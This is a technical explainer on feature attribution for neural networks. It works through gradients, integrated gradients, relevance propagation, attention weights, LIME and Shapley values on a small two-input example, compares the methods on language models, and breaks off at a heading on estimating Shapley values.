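# Explaining which inputs drive a neural network's output: saliency scores, minimal sets and causal chains

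## What is being asked when we ask which inputs drove an output

Feature attribution explains one output of a trained neural network by identifying the parts of the input that drove it. For example, a doctor may want to know which pixels led a network to label an X-ray as diseased, or a researcher may want to know which earlier words led a language model to complete a sentence as it did. The usual answer is a set of numbers, one for each part of the input, often displayed as a heatmap. Other answers are a short list of inputs that are enough to determine the output, or a chain of causes running through the network. Explaining an output is difficult even for someone who can inspect every number in the network, because "which inputs mattered" has several meanings, and they can have different answers for the same network and input.

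### The network as a function

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each kind of object it can label. An input feature is any part of the input that can receive its own score, such as a pixel, a column of a table or a word. The person asking for an explanation picks one output number, called the output score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the network as a function with many input numbers and one output number. An explanation is then a list of attribution scores, one per input feature.

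Between input and output, the numbers pass through layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. Each entry in an intermediate list is a hidden unit. It typically multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). These nonlinear functions make attribution hard. For a purely linear model, as the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* points out, one can multiply each feature's value by its coefficient, and the products add up to the prediction minus a constant.

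Three more terms recur throughout. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input feature. Each slope measures how fast the output score rises as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which a language model reads text. An intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside and observing what changes downstream. This is easy to do on a network. For example, we can blank out a patch of an image and run the network again.

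A heatmap of attribution scores is also called a saliency map, a term from models of human gaze. Koch and Ullman (1985), in *Shifts in selective visual attention*, proposed a mechanism that directs attention to the most conspicuous place in a scene and then to the next. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, describe the saliency map as a two-dimensional map of how conspicuous each location is. A red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, for example, would stand out on it. Neural network researchers soon gave the term another meaning. To prune needless parameters from networks, Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the training objective from deleting that parameter.

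Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, applied that definition to inputs. They scored each point of a brain scan by how much the network's training error changed when that point was removed. For a network that predicted how often people were moving their eyes, the largest cluster of high scores lay in the visual cortex. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the term for single photographs, ranking the pixels of one image by their influence on one class score. Such a map depends on the network and the chosen output, so its bright regions may not be the ones a person would notice first.

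### Four questions in one

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". We can ask whether a small change to a pixel would change the dog score. Simonyan and colleagues write that a large gradient in their maps marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. We can also ask whether the score would fall if the pixel, or a whole patch, were removed. The two answers can easily differ, because a score can be flat near the actual input and drop steeply further away.

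We can also ask whether some features alone would be enough to produce the output. To test this, we keep the dog's head, blank out or vary everything else, and check whether the label holds. Removing a feature tests whether it is needed, and a feature can pass one test and fail the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, report that researchers working on text models measure both comprehensiveness (how far the output moves when the top-ranked features are removed) and sufficiency (how far it moves when only those features are kept).

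Finally, one can ask which change would have altered the outcome, which is usually what a refused loan applicant wants to know. The answer may involve several features at once, and it may give a feature a new value instead of removing it. Sarpong and Commey treat such counterfactual explanations separately from attribution, since these explanations do not divide the prediction into contributions.

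All four questions are about the network. When an applicant's income rises in the real world, their debt-to-income ratio falls, but someone testing the network can change the income input and leave the ratio as it was. Working out the effect of a real change in income requires a model of how the features depend on each other, such as a structural causal model.

### A network with a spare input

A network with two inputs is enough to make the questions disagree:

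f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), at the input (1, 1).

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this network to show how common methods miss inputs whose effect has already reached its maximum. The one hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is 1. Setting x1 alone to 0 changes the hidden unit's value to ReLU(0), which is also 0, so the output stays at 1. The same is true of setting x2 alone to 0. Setting both to 0 raises the hidden unit's value to 1, and the output falls to 0.

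Either input is enough without the other. Such redundancy is common in real inputs. A film review may say "superb" in both its first and last sentences, and a classifier may need only one occurrence to label the review positive.

The arithmetic supports three answers to the question of how much x1 mattered. One is that it did not matter, since the output stays at 1 without it. Another is that it mattered completely, since it keeps the output at 1 even when x2 is 0. A third is that the two inputs share the credit, since together they raise the output from 0 to 1 and the function treats them alike. A method that removes one feature at a time will always give the first answer. That answer is ruled out for methods whose scores must add up to the full rise from 0 to 1, such as integrated gradients (which adds up slopes along a path to the input) and Shapley values (which average a feature's effect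 over combinations of the others). The two kinds of method can therefore disagree on this network without either having a bug.

### Four choices before any computation

Much of the disagreement between methods in practice comes from choices people make before running anything, sometimes without noticing. When two methods conflict, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both explain the same output score over the same units, and then comparing their baselines. It also helps to check whether both contrast the output with the same alternative.

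An explanation depends partly on which output score it explains. An image classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Simonyan and colleagues used the logits. When describing a companion technique for generating images, they explained that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated earlier experiments on bird photographs for which the network assigned substantial probability to two species. Maps computed from the logits looked much the same for both species, while maps computed from the probabilities were almost complementary.

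They then kept only the regions that supported the runner-up species and blurred the rest. With Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, the runner-up's share of the two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 when the map was computed from the logit, and to 0.759 when it was computed from the probability. So the probability maps were better at locating what distinguishes the two species. The logit maps can still be correct, because evidence for one species can also be evidence for its near relative.

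With text, there are more quantities one could explain, because a language model produces a sequence rather than a single number. One can explain the log-probability of the next token, the probability of the whole reply, or a score for whether the answer was correct. The name of a country in the prompt may strongly affect the probability of the token "Paris" but have little effect on the reply's length and tone.

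A class probability already compares one class with all the others, with the strongest rivals counting most, but it is often more useful to name a single rival. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a picture of a spoonbill. The map for "why spoonbill?" highlights the bird's body, with its shape and colour, while the map for "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck. Naming a rival adds little unless the two classes are similar. For a picture of a bull mastiff, a classifier with 1,000 classes allows 999 contrasts, and most of them, including golf ball and minibus, highlight the dog's face. The contrast with a boxer, a similar breed, highlights the snout.

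Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the text case. The language model GPT-2 reads "Can you stop the dog from" and predicts "barking". Ordinary scores usually favour the last word, "from", which does rule out any verb without "-ing" but leaves thousands of candidates. Set "barking" against "crying" and the word that counts is "dog"; set it against "walking" and it is "stop". One of their methods erases a token and compares what happens to the two candidates. Writing q for the model's score, the token's attribution score is

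[q(barking, full text) − q(barking, token erased)] − [q(crying, full text) − q(crying, token erased)].

A large positive value means that the erasure lowers the model's output for "barking" more than for "crying". Yin and Neubig also tested sentences in which grammar determines which input word is relevant. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores generally identified the relevant word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. A contrastive score still concerns the original sentence, whereas asking how to edit that sentence so that the model outputs "crying" would be the counterfactual question again.

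The result depends on what counts as one input. A single pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and their scores must be combined to give one score for the pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude, while the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog adds up the absolute values. Larger units can change the finding, because one pixel of a dog's ear will hardly ever matter alone, but the whole ear might. Similarly, in the two-input network, removing either x1 or x2 alone leaves the output at 1, but removing them as one unit changes it to 0.

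A text model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an explanation has to reduce that list to one score. Adding up the sizes of the output's slopes with respect to those numbers gives a score that can't be negative, so it can't show whether the token pushed the output up or down. Multiplying each slope by the corresponding number and then adding the products keeps the sign. An explanation can also score whole sentences or retrieved documents, but token scores are not directly comparable with sentence scores.

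The remaining choice is the baseline, the value that stands for a feature being absent. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use an all-black image, because the background is black. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog also uses black for a photograph of a fireboat, because the baseline should be a neutral image with a fireboat score near zero. Sarpong and Commey, however, call the all-zeros baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They have a point when the object is dark, since its pixels then barely differ from a black baseline.

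Text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel. Yin and Neubig set the erased token's embedding to zero. Other options are to substitute a special mask token or to paraphrase the sentence. Each may produce an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, and the network's behaviour on such an input may reveal little about how it normally works.

Changing the baseline can eliminate the change in output that needs explaining. The two-input network's output rises by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it doesn't rise between (1, 0) and (1, 1) because it is already 1 at (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey work through the product x1 · x2, where both inputs are needed. The two inputs share the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but x2 gets all of it when the baseline is (1, 0). They argue that both answers are valid because each belongs to a different comparison.

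### Faithful and plausible

Even someone who makes all four choices carefully can produce an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the network. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

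An explanation can also be useful without showing what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and discounting the silly ones, even though the highlights had nothing to do with what the model used.

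According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. Sarpong and Commey object to treating such scores as a measure of faithfulness, because a map can fit the box around an object perfectly while the network relies on something outside the box. A map that looks wrong can also be faithful. In one of the bird photographs that Eriksson and colleagues studied, the map for the top species put heavy weight on a few spots of background, and it may correctly show that the network uses the background.

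Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must go wrong on some inputs. They want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Asking people whether a heatmap for a dog photo looks right doesn't meet this requirement, because their answer depends on what they expect a dog to look like and would be the same whatever the network had computed.

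## Scoring inputs with gradients

The quickest way to score every input feature at once is backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then starts at the output score and works back through the layers, multiplying slopes together to produce one slope per input feature. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one backward pass yields 150,528 slopes, while blanking out the input values one at a time would take 150,528 forward passes.

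### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues justified the plain gradient by analogy with a linear model. If a class score is w · I + b for an image I, the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear approximation holds close to one particular image I0:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I0.

Each pixel's attribution score is the size of its slope. In a 2013 contest, Simonyan and colleagues used maps of these scores to draw boxes around objects, although their network had never trained on boxes. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had box annotations. Large slopes therefore tend to fall on the object, which makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

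The gradient fails when the output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. In the two-input network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the value inside the ReLU is −1 at the input (1, 1). A ReLU is flat for negative values, so the gradient of the output is (0, 0). At (0.3, 0.3), the value inside is 0.4 and the gradient is (1, 1). The zeros at (1, 1) correctly show that a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, but they don't show how the output rose from 0 to 1.

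### Gradient times input

A common next step is to multiply each slope by the feature's value:

score of feature i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i.

Multiplying each gradient by its input value takes almost no extra computation and extends the coefficient-times-value rule for linear models. For a deep network, each product estimates how much the output would fall if the feature went to zero and the gradient stayed constant along the way. The method therefore implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out.

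The slope rarely stays constant. For a photograph of a fireboat, the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog reports a network score of 0.999961, but the products across the image sum to only 0.000046. As the image brightens gradually from black, the score flattens out at about a fifth of full brightness. The two-input network again gets (0, 0) because both slopes are zero.

The products can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the unit outputs 0 and x gets a score of 0. At x = 10.01, the unit outputs only 0.01, but x gets a score of 10.01 and the constant gets a score of −10.

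### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that slopes fluctuate sharply over distances too small to see. They shifted an image by an amount of noise invisible to a person. The slopes for one pixel changed greatly along the way, although the network kept labelling the image correctly. Their remedy is to add fresh random noise to the image n times and average the maps:

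smoothed map = (1/n) × the sum of the n maps M(x + noise).

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) found that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that results changed little beyond 50 samples, so the method takes about 50 forward and backward passes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found that the smoothed maps consistently looked more coherent than plain gradients. They were judging appearance, however, and they concede that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would hide pixels that the decision depends on.

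Smoothing also does little to fix saturation. Suppose the inputs of the two-input network range from 0 to 1 and we add 20% noise to each. The ReLU becomes active only when the noise lowers their sum by more than 1. This happens about once in 5,000 samples, so each input's average score is about 0.0002.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes from further away. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and average each feature's slope along the way. They then multiply the average by the distance the feature has moved:

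IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα, where ∂F/∂x_i is evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′).

These scores satisfy completeness: they add up to F(x) − F(x′). To derive this, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the output a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores IG_i, so the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). A ReLU network has kinks where the slope is undefined, but they don't change the integral if the line crosses them only at isolated points.

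For the two-input network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The output's slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 0.5 and each input moves by 1, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). They add up to the output's rise from 0 to 1.

In practice, a computer adds up the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, there are too few points. With five points, the two-input network's scores are 0.4 each, and their total of 0.8 doesn't match the change in output.

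Gradient-based scores can expose faults in a network. In one chemistry model, several atoms of a molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which never fully combined the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Other methods are still reasonable. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley values give each input half. They call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". A theorem covered later limits what any complete and linear method can establish.

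### A black pixel on a black baseline

Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero, whatever the slopes are. Suppose a one-pixel network responds to darkness, f(x) = 1 − x, and its input is a black pixel, x = 0, so the output is 1. The pixel scores 0 × (−1) = 0 with a black baseline, (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 with a white one, and 0.5 with a mid-grey one. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it isn't multiplied by that factor, and it gives the pixel a slope of −1.

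Smilkov and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If zero stands for black, a map that multiplies slopes by pixel values can never highlight the ball. An all-black baseline may still pass the usual check, that its output should be near zero, because it shows no ball. The scores still add up correctly, but they are all assigned to the white background.

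A baseline of another single colour hides pixels of that colour instead, so a grey baseline gives grey pixels a score of zero. Besides blurred and average images, Sarpong and Commey list random training examples as baselines. If the scores are averaged over many such examples, a pixel is certain to score zero only if it matches all of them. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues use several shuffled versions of the original sequence as baselines and average the results. Other proposals change the path instead, for example by gradually sharpening a blurred image.

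Averaging takes a lot of computation, since ten baselines with 50 points each require 500 backward passes. It also changes what the input is compared with. Nobody has found a baseline that is right for every purpose, so a map is hard to interpret unless its maker reports the baseline.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by working at a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of network that slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over all positions in feature map A_k to get one weight, a_k, and then combines the maps:

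heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k a_k × A_k).

The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it needs no baseline. Its main weakness is that the map is coarse, because a late layer may have a grid of only 7 by 7 cells to stretch over the whole image. If the image contains several similar objects, the map may highlight only one.

Some users multiply the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation to add detail. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes on the backward pass, and Shrikumar and colleagues object that discarding them can hide inputs that count against the class. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures but was the worst at separating two objects in one image. It also fails checks that randomise the network's weights.

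### Relevance propagation and its bookkeeping

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the output score itself. The output unit starts with the whole score as its relevance. Each unit j then passes its relevance R_j back to its inputs, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / (Σ_k x_k w_kj + ε)] × R_j.

Here w_ij is the weight from input i to unit j, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. At a ReLU, the relevance passes through unchanged. The conservation rule requires total relevance to be the same in every layer, so one can relate each relevance value to the original output (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024, *AttnLRP*).

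Conservation doesn't guarantee that the inputs receive any relevance, because constants can also absorb it. The output of the two-input network is 1 − h, where h is the value of the hidden unit. At (1, 1), h is 0, so the constant 1 supplies the whole output and takes all the relevance. The inputs get (0, 0). These scores don't show how the inputs affect the output, even though the total is conserved if we count constants as extra units. Gradient times input gave the same scores. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains why by showing that LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are.

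DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the input with a baseline. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the value going into the unit. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the value going into the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying back through the network gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 for each input. This matches the integrated gradients result and takes one backward pass, plus a forward pass for each of the two points.

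Both LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious defect because the scores then depend partly on the network's implementation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using an LRP rule that splits relevance equally between two factors. The product x1 · x2 · x3 at (2, 3, 4) is 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x1 · x2) · x3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x1 · (x2 · x3). Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each input 8 in both cases.

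### Relevance in transformers

Products of this kind matter because attention uses them in transformers, which include language models and many current vision models. For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, using a softmax so that the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each token's value vector (a list of numbers computed from that token) by its weight and adds up the results. A token can therefore affect the output through its value vector or by changing the weights, and LRP has to divide the relevance between these two routes.

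AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. It then passes the weights' share back through a linear approximation of the softmax. A softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the constant term in the approximation absorbs part of the relevance. The method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers and found it more faithful than the alternatives, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which had not solved the problem of noisy gradients in large transformers.

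An earlier variant, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights constant and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. You et al. compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP on film reviews, using BERT, an older language model. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one token at a time, but AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of score. Leave-one-out is a questionable standard because it gives both inputs of the two-input network a score of zero. The result shows only that the softmax step makes LRP a worse substitute for removing tokens, not that CP-LRP is more faithful.

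Relevance methods also need a rule for every new kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by applying rules to the graph of operations that deep-learning software already records. *HiLRP* (2026) breaks many kinds of attention into four classes of operation, so a few rules cover them all. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores while a model is running to reduce false statements about images. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP, written as the input times a modified gradient, to forecasting models.

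### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem usable as attribution scores, and a forward pass already produces them. The simplest approach averages the weight on each input token over all layers and heads. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses this average as a baseline.

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a token, but the token's effect also depends on its value vector. If one token has weight 0.9 and value 0.01, and another has weight 0.1 and value 5, their contributions are 0.009 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes far more. Achtibat et al. add that attention weights are the same whichever output one wants to explain, and that they leave out the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have located factual knowledge. You et al. cite evidence that transformers can work surprisingly well with fixed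 attention patterns instead of learned ones.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often disagreed with gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test must take the rest of the model into account. Even if other weights could have produced the same output, the actual weights may still describe how this model produced it.

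The critics are right that a token's weight is not the same as its contribution to the output. Whether weights are useful for finding important tokens is an empirical question, and in recent results they have done better than the theory would suggest.

### Results on current language models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared attention, gradients and a new method, LTP, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LTP starts from the vector that represents the target token at the output and carries it back through the network, holding the activations at their actual values. This produces one vector for each input position, and a token's score is the product of its position's vector and its embedding. Like AttnLRP, LTP follows both the value vectors and the attention weights, and it needs one forward and one backward pass.

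Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and separately did the same to all the other tokens. The totals below are higher when zeroing the top-ranked tokens lowers the probability of the correct next token and zeroing the others preserves it.

| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
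| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Average attention beat integrated gradients on all three tasks and nearly matched LTP on reading comprehension, where a short passage contains the answer. It trailed LTP by much more on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, did worse than average attention on every task. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the source of LTP's softmax approximation, so it doesn't show whether LTP or AttnLRP is better. LTP's scores don't add up to the output score, although they come closer than those from gradient times input.

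Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine gradients with attention in a method called Grad-ELLM. For each generated token, they compute the slope w_c of its logit with respect to each number c in an attention layer's output. Input token i then scores

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c × λ_i × v_ic),

where v_ic is the matching number in the token's value vector and λ_i is a softened attention weight. They add up the results over layers and normalise them.

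In the tests on Llama and Mistral, every method kept or removed the same expected number of words. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence that it is better. Its larger lead, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, and the two methods are level at about 0.55 on the other four datasets. On the other model, its lead was only 0.520 against 0.517. No method won consistently on sufficiency. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Integrated gradients ran with 16 points, fewer than its inventors recommend, so its results may understate how well it can perform.

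Jantsch and colleagues found that plain gradients performed close to random, while Huang and Chan found them among the best methods on sufficiency for one of their models. Because the rankings depend so much on the test, neither study is a good reason to rely on a single method for a new model.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Passes per output score | Where it applies | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
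| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Any differentiable network | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | Any differentiable network | About (0.0002, 0.0002) |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Any differentiable network | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Convolutional networks | – |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Layers with a suitable rule | (0, 0) |
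| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | Layers with a suitable rule | (0.5, 0.5) |
| AttnLRP, LTP | About 1 forward, 1 backward | Transformers | – |
| Average attention | 1 forward | Transformers | – |

The plain gradient is a reasonable first method to try, and it takes little enough compute to serve as a filter inside other tools, for example to pick which neurons a solver should examine. If a sensible baseline exists, integrated gradients is the safest choice when the scores must sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, or when two differently built networks must be compared fairly. It requires no changes to the network's code. For a convolutional image classifier, Grad-CAM quickly finds the relevant region but not the relevant pixels.

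Compute matters more with language models, because each generated token is a separate output to explain. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 backward passes with AttnLRP and 50,000 with integrated gradients at 50 points per token. This favours AttnLRP and LTP for long texts, although LTP needs a lot of memory to store the activations of the whole forward pass. Average attention needs even less compute and may be good enough for finding the passage that contains an answer.

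All of these methods need access to the inside of the model. When a company offers a model only through an interface that returns text or probabilities, outsiders can't compute gradients or read attention weights, so they have to change the input and see how the output changes.

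## Scoring inputs by removing them

Methods that change the input and compare the outputs usually remove features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 such methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to turn the effects of many removals into one score per feature.

### One feature at a time

*Occlusion* covers part of an image and measures how far the output score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs to check whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. The text version, leave-one-out, erases one word at a time. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied it to words, phrases and hidden units. It also looked for inputs that mislead the model by finding erasures that improve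 its decision.

Both methods miss redundancy. In the two-input network at (1, 1), either input alone keeps the output at 1, so both methods give each input a score of 0. A method has to remove several features together to detect their joint effect.

### Random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) blacks out random parts of an image many times. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's score as the average output over all masks that keep the pixel:

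score of pixel i = E[ f(masked image) | mask keeps pixel i ].

RISE draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly. Masking pixels independently would create far too many possible masks, and small scattered changes can alter a classifier's output sharply when they shouldn't. On a photograph of several sheep, a classifier gave some probability to "cow", and the RISE map for that label highlighted the one black sheep.

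For the two-input network, the output is 1 whenever the mask keeps x1, so x1 scores 1, and so does x2. RISE doesn't subtract the average output without the input, so only the differences between scores within a map are informative. For example, if we add a third input that the network ignores and keep each input half the time, the third input still scores 0.75.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the masked outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and switch random subsets of them off. They then fit a linear function g(z) = w0 + Σ_i w_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not. The fit minimises

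Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²),

where D(z) is the distance from the original input, so lightly masked copies count most. The weights w_i are the attribution scores, and a limit on how many can be nonzero keeps the explanation short. ContextCite, a tool for tracing a language model's answer to its sources, also fits a sparse linear model to masked inputs.

The scores can depend heavily on the width σ. Suppose we fit LIME to all four masks of the two-input network, and each removed input multiplies a mask's weight by q. Both scores then equal q/(1 + q). They are 0.5 when all masks have equal weight (q = 1), but only about 0.09 when q = 0.1, which is close to the leave-one-out scores.

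LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also note a limit of the method, which is that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why.

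### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are input features, and v(S) is the output score when only the features in set S are present. We remove the features one by one, credit each with the drop it causes, and average over all possible orders. The two-input network has two orders:

| Order of removal | Output | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
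|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 → 1 → 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 → 1 → 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding features back in the reverse order gives the same credits, and the usual formula is written for additions. With d features,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

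Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the scores satisfy completeness, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. The proof breaks v into a weighted sum of simple functions, each equal to 1 if a certain group of features is all present and 0 otherwise. Under the four conditions, the 1 must be split equally among the group's members. For the two-input network, v is "x1 is present" plus "x2 is present" minus "both are present", so x1 gets 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

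Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified several earlier methods under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all explain an output with a linear function of which features are present. Within that class, only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions. One condition is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The theorem takes as given v, the value assigned to each subset of features, so it doesn't settle how to remove a feature.

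### Estimating Shapley values

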